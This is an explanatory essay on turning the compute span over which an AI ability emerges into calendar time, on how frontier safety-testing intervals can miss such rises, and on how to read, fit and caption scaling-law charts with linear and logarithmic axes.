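Across frontier models, meaning the largest of their time, suppose that training compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The rise then takes

$$\frac{\ln(x_{90}/x_{10})}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

The time an ability takes to emerge depends on the 10–90 difference within a training run and on the 10–90 ratio across frontier models. If the ratio is 10 and the rise ends when the run does, the rise takes up 90% of the run, or 81 days of a 90-day run. Across frontier models whose compute grows fivefold a year, the same rise takes $\ln(10)/\ln(5)$, or about 1.4 years.

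Within the run, how long a tenfold rise in compute takes depends on when it occurs. The rise between 1% and 10% of the way through takes only eight days. Across frontier models, every tenfold rise takes 1.4 years, whether it starts at 10²² operations or 10²⁶. As long as growth stays steady, equal distances on a logarithmic compute axis therefore represent equal amounts of calendar time. The logarithmic axis is the right one for estimating when new models will have an ability, and a linear axis is right for judging how long a rise lasts within a run.

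The shape of the curve on a log axis also carries over to calendar time. The saturating curve with $B = 1$ slows down from the start of a run, but if finished models follow the same curve, their scores rise faster each year until they reach half the total gain. Apparent acceleration on a log-x chart can therefore match real acceleration per year, even when progress per operation is slowing.

The 10–90 rise of the longest ScaleRL run, from 3,000 to about 39,700 GPU-hours, would take a day and a half on 1,000 GPUs. If developers instead reached those amounts of compute in successive models, with compute growing fivefold a year, the rise would take 1.6 years.

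### Growth in frontier compute

Epoch AI reports fivefold yearly growth in its November 2026 update, which amounts to a doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate has a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, so a tenfold rise takes between 1.3 and 1.7 years.

That rate may not last. Part of the growth came from training runs, which have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that source of growth, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. The slowdown could be larger, because Epoch AI also attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and removing a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale would leave 2.9-fold a year. Developers could make up the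 difference by using more chips.

Chip supply is another constraint. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI expects this to become harder as the leading companies' share of the total grows. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The table shows how long the same two rises would take at different growth rates.

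| Growth in training compute | Factor per year | Threefold rise (months) | Tenfold rise (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of Epoch AI's interval | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| Lower end of the interval | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Run length stops growing | 3.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Growth falls to that of new chip capacity | 2.5 | 14 | 30 |

A slowdown in compute growth would lengthen the time between models without changing the ability's 10–90 ratio, so the curve would look the same on a chart with compute on a logarithmic x-axis.

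### Effective compute

These conversions assume that only the amount of compute changes. But developers also find better training methods, so a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for these improvements. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) defined it as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements in technique. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, the effective compute of a model trained with it is twice its actual compute.

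A 10–90 ratio from a single model family usually compares models trained with the same methods, so converting it to years requires the growth rate of effective compute, which also counts gains from better methods. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that rate at about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes 10 months, compared with 17 months for actual compute growing fivefold a year. The estimate therefore implies a threefold yearly gain from better methods, the same figure that Ord assumed.

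The essay is presented as speculative. In its main scenario, AI systems fully automate AI research, and the median estimate is that effective compute would then grow about a millionfold in the first year. At that rate, a tenfold rise would take about two months.

Effective compute also treats every improvement as if it helped all abilities equally. A method that helps with mathematics more than translation brings mathematical abilities forward by more, which a single growth rate can't show. Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, but loss would miss much of what a finished model gains from fine-tuning, better prompts or access to tools. These can add an ability without moving the model along a compute axis.

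One way around these problems is to measure capability over time without using compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They modelled each score as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic S-curve, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its steepness. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

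Under this formula, a score goes from 10% to 90% when capability rises by $\ln(81)/\alpha_b$. At 0.55 units a year, that takes about $8/\alpha_b$ years, or two years on a benchmark with a steepness of 4. The calculation needs no estimate of compute or algorithmic progress, but it does assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found exceptions, such as several Claude models that did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

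Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, a given gain takes 43% as long. Epoch AI fits a single fivefold growth rate to training compute since 2020, so a forecast based on compute alone would have missed this acceleration.

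### Jumps measured in years

New models come out at irregular intervals, which can make steady progress look sudden. With compute growing fivefold a year, a threefold rise takes about eight months. If a developer releases one model a year, the whole rise can fall between two releases, and users get the new ability in a single day.

Measuring a technological jump in years of progress at the earlier rate helps separate a real acceleration from a long wait. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, did this for past technologies. In its worked example, a measure has been growing by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts recorded jumps of more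 than 10 years and classed those of more than 100 as large.

Subtracting the time that passed solves the problem of irregular releases. If a developer releases nothing for two years and then releases a model with two years' worth of progress, the jump is zero. Using years also lets us compare measures with different units, such as the size of ships and the speed of cars.

The result still depends on which earlier trend the researcher chooses. AI Impacts usually treats trends as linear or exponential, and leans towards exponential when the data are ambiguous. For land speed records, AI Impacts found no jump of more than 10 years compared with a single linear trend. When it divided the same history into several linear trends, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

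GPT-3's three-digit addition scores show how much the choice between a linear and an exponential trend can matter. If OpenAI had released the eight models one at a time as compute grew fivefold a year, accuracy would have risen from 0.15% to 0.90% over two and a half years, then to 8.4% in the next five months. On a linear trend of 0.3 points a year, that last gain would take 25 years, so the jump is about 24 years ahead of trend. On an exponential trend, with accuracy doubling roughly every year, the same gain would take only three years, so the jump is less than three years ahead. The evidence for either trend is weak, because the smallest model got only three of the 2,000 sums right.

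Ten years is also a very high threshold for AI. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases almost ten-million-fold in a decade, so a jump equal to even one year of progress would matter to someone planning safety tests.

Developers now use similar units to define dangerous acceleration. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) involves a doubling of the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, a doubled rate means 81-fold growth, since the yearly factors multiply. A tenfold rise would then take about six months instead of nearly 13. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets one threshold at a fivefold acceleration. A model would cross it by producing an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and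 sustaining that pace for several months.

### Abilities that appear between safety tests

Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies both spaced safety tests by effective compute. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, including during training. It also committed to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

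An ability that emerges over a threefold increase in compute can make most of its gain between two tests spaced fourfold apart in compute. Suppose a developer that tests at this spacing trains a model for 90 days, using the same methods as for the last model it tested but five times the compute. If checkpoints are roughly equivalent to finished models, the new model matches the old one on day 18 and reaches four times its compute on day 72, when the next test is due. An ability that reaches 10% of its gain by day 20 and 90% by day 60 has a 10–90 ratio of 3. If it follows the saturating curve, the old model had 7% of the gain when it was tested, and the new model has 95% on day 72. The developer runs no test during the 40 days in which the ability rises from 10% to 90%.

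If the rise is equally likely to start anywhere on a logarithmic axis, it will fall entirely between tests about 21% of the time. Testing at every doubling of compute guarantees at least one test during a rise that spans a threefold increase in compute. In the example, the extra test comes on day 36, when about half of the gain in ability has occurred.

Anthropic tried to deal with this risk through a safety buffer, aiming to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would arise. Because this sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold spacing between tests, at least one test would fall between the warning sign and the danger. In the worst case, the warning sign would appear just after one test, and by the next test the danger would be at 1.5 times the current effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year across successive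 models, that leaves about eight weeks. In the 90-day run, where the next test comes on day 72, it leaves 36 days, which is longer than the rest of the run.

The buffer works only if researchers know how far ahead of the danger the warning sign will appear. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

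In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement and kept the fourfold interval. It also extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. OpenAI's April 2025 policy and Anthropic's July 2026 policy have no compute-based interval.

| Policy | When testing or reporting takes place |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months |
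| OpenAI, December 2023 | Tests after a more than 2-fold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests after a 4-fold increase in effective compute, or 6 months of post-training improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests before deployments that could reach a danger threshold, and at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus separate analyses of significantly more capable or riskier models |

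Anthropic can test more often than it publishes risk reports, so the gaps between its tests may be shorter than the gaps between its reports. OpenAI has continued to revise its approach, introducing a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before wider use inside the company. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered its original framework obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking.

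When progress speeds up, compute grows more between tests held at fixed calendar intervals. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute roughly doubles in three months and grows 3.9-fold in six, close to the intervals in the original policies. If the rate of progress doubled, compute would grow 225-fold a year and 15-fold in six months. A threefold rise would then take about ten weeks and could easily fall between two tests six months apart. Testing after every fourfold increase would require a test about every three months at that rate, but could miss gains from new tools or fine-tuning, which is why Anthropic originally used both calendar and compute intervals.

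Tests tied to deployment can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but they may give little warning during training. In a 90-day run that uses compute at a steady rate, the last threefold rise in total compute takes the final 60 days. If an ability develops over that rise and the developer tests only after the run, the developer learns of the ability when it is almost fully developed.

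## How to read and present a scaling result

Anyone who plans safety tests around a scaling curve has to read it correctly. Experiments with ecologists and the general public suggest that many people misread logarithmic axes, most often by misjudging how steep a change is or whether it is speeding up.

### Ecologists and logarithmic axes

Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America for *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*. They received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. The survey randomly displayed each graph with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. On the study's overall measure, 93% of respondents correctly read the linear graphs and 56% the logarithmic ones. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%.

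An earlier conference abstract, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), breaks the results down by type of question. The graphs showed how rabbit and chipmunk populations changed with distance from the edge of a habitat. On either scale, at least 98% of respondents could tell whether a population rose or fell. When asked whether the change was accelerating, constant or decelerating, 91% were right on a linear scale but only 30% on a logarithmic one, about the same as guessing at random among the three answers.

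Menge writes in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* that respondents' understanding didn't vary with age or career stage, and that their confidence was unrelated to how well they did. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread the range on its axes as 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰ metres instead of 1 to 100 metres.

### COVID-19 graphs

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, randomly assigned 2,074 US residents to see the country's COVID-19 deaths on a linear or a logarithmic vertical axis. They asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April 2020 or between 6 and 12 April. In the linear group, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection, the paper's regression implies 92% and 10%. Guessing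 would have produced higher scores than the logarithmic group's, so people in that group probably compared heights on the page, and a logarithmic vertical axis makes later increases look smaller.

The blog post *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) compares the two groups' forecasts of total deaths a week later. On average, the logarithmic group predicted 71,250 and the linear group 63,429. The actual figure was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident. The linear axis helped, but more than half of that group's predictions still fell outside the 99% range of a standard statistical forecast.

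The evidence that the axis changes people's policy views is weaker. In a simple comparison, the two groups didn't differ significantly in their support for closing businesses, preferred reopening date, or attitudes to masks. Differences appeared only when Romano and colleagues added control variables. One of these was whether people had understood the graph, which the axis had affected. Controlling for a consequence of the treatment can produce a difference that the treatment didn't cause.

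Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, found that a graph's scale had no effect on policy views. They divided 2,500 Canadians into three groups, who saw a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. All three groups gave nearly the same support for confinement and expected it to last about the same length of time. The researchers suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen many such graphs. More than half gave confinement the maximum score of 10, which left little room for a graph to raise support. The study didn't test understanding, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that many people misread the logarithmic version.

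Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, report mixed results from a series of online experiments. In two of them, with 266 and 403 participants, people who saw logarithmic graphs made larger errors when forecasting virus cases, but only in an analysis the researchers chose afterwards. The tests they had registered in advance found no significant difference. Logarithmic graphs affected impressions more consistently. In a study of 265 people, those who saw linear graphs rated the virus's growth at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who saw logarithmic graphs. Only 43% of the participants could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph. In another experiment, a video explanation of less than two minutes narrowed the gap in impressions but didn't close it.

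In one task, 384 people ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double, and they did about equally well with linear and logarithmic graphs. The task suits a logarithmic vertical axis because the slope shows the growth rate directly. A reader of the blog post by Romano and colleagues objected that the researchers had asked only questions that linear graphs make easy. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule out better results for logarithmic graphs on other questions.

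### From vertical axes to horizontal ones

All these experiments used a logarithmic vertical axis or two logarithmic axes. Menge's team left out graphs with only one logarithmic axis because their design had room for only a few factors. The results may not carry over to charts where only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, because these make late growth look steeper, while a logarithmic vertical axis makes it look flatter. Someone who judges by distance on the page would therefore underestimate a late rise on a COVID-19 graph and overestimate its speed on a scaling curve.

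None of the experiments measured how often this happens with scaling curves, or whether AI researchers do better than ecologists. The procedure below therefore relies mainly on the arithmetic of the axes. In its invented example, a developer trains seven models by the same method and asks each one 1,000 open-ended questions with five-token answers, on which guessing scores about zero.

| Training compute (operations) | Exact match (%) | Correct tokens (%) | Gain in exact match per added 10²² operations (points) | Gain in exact match per tenfold increase (points) |
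|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1 | 40 | – | – |
| 3 × 10²¹ | 2 | 46 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 10²² | 4 | 53 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 × 10²² | 12 | 65 | 4.0 | 17 |
| 10²³ | 45 | 85 | 4.7 | 63 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 82 | 96 | 1.9 | 78 |
| 10²⁴ | 95 | 99 | 0.2 | 25 |

### Name the input and the clock

An axis labelled "scale" could show parameters, tokens, steps, operations or GPU-hours, and the same scores can form a different curve against each. The label should name the unit, and the caption should explain what the count includes, such as whether it covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Of the 51 scaling papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), 15 don't explain how they counted training operations or parameters.

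The caption should also identify the points as checkpoints from one run or as separately trained models, because readers need this to convert compute into time. In the example, each point is a separate, finished model.

A logarithmic axis is easier to read with actual values printed on it. *Logarithmic scales*, a page on Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, warns against printing the logarithms instead. If the axis runs from 21 to 24, a reader who misses the word "log" in the title will get the scale completely wrong.

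### Give the ratio and the difference

The ratio is the right measure for planning the next model in a series, and the difference is the right one for budgeting compute or watching a run, so a reader needs both. To calculate them, the chart-maker first has to estimate where the score crosses 10% and 90%. If the score is $y_1$ at compute $x_1$ and $y_2$ at compute $x_2$, a straight line between the two points on a logarithmic axis reaches a score of $s$ where

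$$\log_{10}x=\log_{10}x_1+\frac{s-y_1}{y_2-y_1}\left(\log_{10}x_2-\log_{10}x_1\right).$$

In the example, 10% is three quarters of the way from 4% to 12%, so the score reaches 10% near 2.3 × 10²² operations. It reaches 90% near 6.3 × 10²³. The ratio between the two compute levels is about 28, and the difference is about 6.1 × 10²³ operations, or 61% of the compute used for the largest run.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Connecting the data points with straight lines on a linear axis would put the crossings at 2.5 × 10²² and 7.3 × 10²³ operations, which barely changes the ratio but raises the difference to 71% of the largest run. Even if we assume that scores never fall as compute grows, we know only that the 10% crossing lies between 10²² and 3 × 10²² operations, and the 90% crossing between 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴. The ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 100, and the difference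 from 27% to 99% of the largest run.

The example uses absolute scores of 10% and 90%, whereas the 10–90 ratio defined earlier uses 10% and 90% of the total gain. These thresholds are the same only if the score starts at zero and levels off at 100%. If the score in the example started at 1% and levelled off at 95%, the thresholds based on gain would be 10.4% and 85.6%, the ratio would fall to 17, and the difference would fall to 39% of the largest run. The caption has to specify whether the thresholds are absolute scores or shares of the total gain.

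Whether to convert the ratio or the difference in compute into time depends on whether the time is measured across successive models or within one training run. If the compute in the table came from frontier models whose training compute grew fivefold a year, a 28-fold rise would take about two years. In a 90-day run that ended at 10²⁴ operations and followed the same curve, the rise would take about 55 days.

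### Show both axes and mark every model

On a logarithmic axis, the example looks like emergence, because accuracy rises only 3 points in the first third of the chart and 41 in the second. On a linear axis, accuracy rises almost steadily up to 10²³ operations. If a straight line is drawn from the first model to the fifth, the three models in between are each less than two points away from it. After 10²³ operations, the gain per operation falls sharply. The apparent take-off at 10²² operations therefore comes from the logarithmic axis. The slowdown after 10²³ is real, but the logarithmic axis hides its start.

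A linear chart alone would be a poor substitute. If it were 100 millimetres wide and started at zero, four of the seven models would fall within the first 3 millimetres, and a reader couldn't check the claim about steady growth. Placing linear and logarithmic panels side by side avoids both problems, although none of the experiments above tested whether this helps readers. Romano and colleagues considered adding a group that would see both graphs, but decided to keep the other groups larger.

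Each model needs its own marker. A smooth curve without markers would hide that the rise from 12% to 82% has only one model between its ends. Markers can also distinguish data used in a fit from data used to check it. Khatri and colleagues use solid lines for the range they fitted, dashed lines for the forecast beyond it, and crosses for later results.

### Add a finer score, the chance level and the test size

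Exact match should appear alongside a score that gives partial credit. In the example, exact match rises only from 1% to 4% over the first tenfold increase in compute, but the share of correct tokens rises from 40% to 53%, so the models were improving throughout the stretch that looks flat. The share of correct tokens also climbs fastest between 3 × 10²² and 10²³ operations, where it gains 20 points, so the strictness of exact match doesn't explain the whole bend.

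Each score should come with its own chance level. If every token is a digit, random guessing gets about 10% of the tokens right but almost none of the full answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score of 12% would be worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and the first four models in the table would appear to have learned nothing.

The number of questions determines how small a difference can be distinguished from noise. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.3 points at a score of 1% and 0.4 points at 2%. The gap between the first two models is ten correct answers, which is less than two standard errors, so the rate of 5.0 points in the top row of gains could be mostly noise.

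### Show repeated runs separately

As in the earlier addition experiments, an average can hide a split between failed and successful runs. Suppose the developer trains five models at 10²³ operations with different random seeds, and they score 5, 8, 60, 74 and 78%. Their average is 45%, the same as for five models that score 43, 44, 45, 46 and 47%. Plotting each run as a separate dot would reveal the split in the first group, but plotting only the mean with an error bar would not.

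Repeated runs also show how large a difference between two methods has to be before it is unlikely to be noise. For example, Khatri and colleagues used the variation between three runs of their standard recipe to judge whether changes to it had helped.

Few developers can afford to repeat their largest run, but they can still repeat the smaller ones and label the large model's result as coming from a single run.

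### Compare systems at the same compute

Suppose another developer publishes a single model, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, that scores 97%. It beats the best model in the table by two points but used three times the compute, so nobody can tell whether its training method is better. If the developer also trained a model with 10²³ operations and it scored 82%, the comparison would be much clearer, because the first family needed three times as much compute to reach 82%.

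In Forethought's essay on log-x charts, Ord asks for at least this much overlap when a company compares a new model with its old one. He would also like lines for brute force and human performance. His example is a 2024 chart from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, showing scores on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. People's scores rose more steeply with extra time than any model's. A comparison at a single time limit would not have shown this.

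### Fit rival curves and hold out the largest runs

The best check on a fitted curve is to fit it without the largest runs and then predict them. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its formulas this way, on the grounds that people mainly use scaling laws to extrapolate. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a law for loss to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and used it to predict the loss of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. The paper's chart shows the fitted runs as circles and the held-out runs as squares.

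Accuracy is harder to predict than loss. The next table shows predictions for the last two models in the invented example, made by fitting five different curves to the first five models. The S-curve is the symmetrical one from earlier, with its ceiling set at 100%.

| Curve fitted to the five smallest models | Prediction at 3 × 10²³ | Prediction at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis | 42% | 52% |
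| Straight line on a linear axis | over 100% | over 100% |
| Exact-match formula | 71% | 87% |
| S-curve, fitted to the log-odds of the scores | 60% | 82% |
| S-curve, fitted to the scores themselves | 80% | 96% |
| Invented score | 82% | 95% |

The straight line on a linear axis described the first five models well but failed immediately beyond them. The two S-curves use the same formula and data, yet their predictions at 3 × 10²³ operations differ by 20 points. Converting scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, turns the S-curve into a straight line, which is convenient to fit. It also gives the tiny differences between 1%, 2% and 4% much more influence on the fit. Li and colleagues warn about a similar problem with power laws, where taking logarithms before fitting exaggerates errors at small values. They found the practice very common.

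The S-curve fitted to the scores themselves comes closest, but the data are invented, so this result is not evidence about real models. A real forecaster should publish all five predictions and choose the preferred curve before looking at the held-out models, because choosing it afterwards would make the held-out results part of the fit.

### Two captions for one chart

The logarithmic panel alone could easily carry this caption:

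> Accuracy against training compute. The ability is absent below 10²² operations and then emerges suddenly.

"Absent" is wrong because the model at 10²² operations answered 40 of the 1,000 questions correctly, when guessing would have got about none. "Suddenly" is wrong if it refers to compute, since the rise took most of the largest run's budget. The caption also omits the test, the scoring rule and the number of models. An accurate version is longer:

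> Both panels show exact-match accuracy on 1,000 open-ended questions for seven models, with compute on a linear axis (left) and a logarithmic axis (right). There was one training run at each amount of compute. Guessing scores about zero. Markers are finished models, and the lines between them are interpolations. Accuracy reaches 10% near 2.3 × 10²² operations and 90% near 6.3 × 10²³. The second amount is about 28 times the first (possible range 10 to 100), and the difference between them is 61% of the largest run's compute (possible range 27% to 99%). Accuracy rises at a roughly steady rate per operation up to 10²³ operations, then slows.

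If there is room for only one sentence, the one with the ratio and the difference is the most useful. Readers can get a sense of the shape from the chart, but they can't easily judge from the chart alone how much compute a rise took.

### Published guidance on scaling-law fits

Researchers have published much more advice on fitting curves than on drawing them. Li and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the formula, the training setup, data collection and the fitting method. Its questions include how many models the researchers trained, how they counted parameters and operations, which checkpoints they used, and whether they validated the law. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) also warns that the fitting method, the starting values and the choice of validation can change a study's conclusions.

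Many papers do not meet these standards. The table shows how many of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed provide each kind of information.

| Information provided | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definition of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
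| Scores or checkpoints | 17 |

Most of the papers also don't report meaningful validation of their scaling law. Of those that give the number of data points behind each fit, most used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Li and colleagues refitted power laws to three sets of training runs and found that almost every choice affected the result. For example, leaving out the largest models substantially changed the recommended balance between model size and training data.

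Sources disagree on whether to include checkpoints from during training when fitting a scaling curve. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites Choshen and colleagues (2024), who found that including them made predictions substantially more accurate than using finished models alone. Li and colleagues found that checkpoints sometimes made fits more stable, but that the benefit was unreliable and depended on other choices. A sensible compromise is to fit the curve with and without checkpoints and mark them differently from finished models on the chart.

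The actuarial study trains every model five times and averages the predictions, which reduces noise when the goal is a smooth law. *Predict before you train* keeps only the run with the lowest loss for each combination of model size and compute. Both methods are reasonable for forecasting how well a careful developer could do, but they remove evidence of whether an ability appears in some runs and not in others. A study of emergence should therefore publish every run.

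Percentage errors in loss can make a prediction look more precise than it is, because loss changes very slowly with compute. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to 221 language models with up to 4 billion parameters and tested them on 23 larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a formula that allows the line to bend. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.05, those errors are equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 30% and 17%. Reporting the error in terms of compute as well would help readers judge whether it matters.

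A careful fit does not guarantee that a trend will continue. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as empirical regularities that may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience.

The checklist and the procedure address different problems, so they work best together. A study could describe its fit perfectly and still present a rise as sudden when it took most of the study's compute budget. Another could draw both panels and report both widths, but forecast poorly because of an undisclosed fitting choice.

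### When a logarithmic axis is enough

A single panel with a logarithmic axis is enough when the question is about multiples. A developer who wants to know how much less compute a new method needs for the same score can read the ratio from the horizontal distance between the two curves. The same panel is enough for forecasting the next model in a series, or its date if compute grows steadily.

Loss curves don't need a linear panel if the aim is to check for departures from a power law, because these are easy to see when both axes are logarithmic.

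A logarithmic axis alone is not enough to support claims about how quickly an ability appeared during a run, how much compute a further gain will take, or whether returns are diminishing, because these claims concern differences in compute. If a wide range of model sizes makes a linear panel unreadable, the chart-maker can limit the panel to the part where the score rises, or state the difference in compute in the caption.
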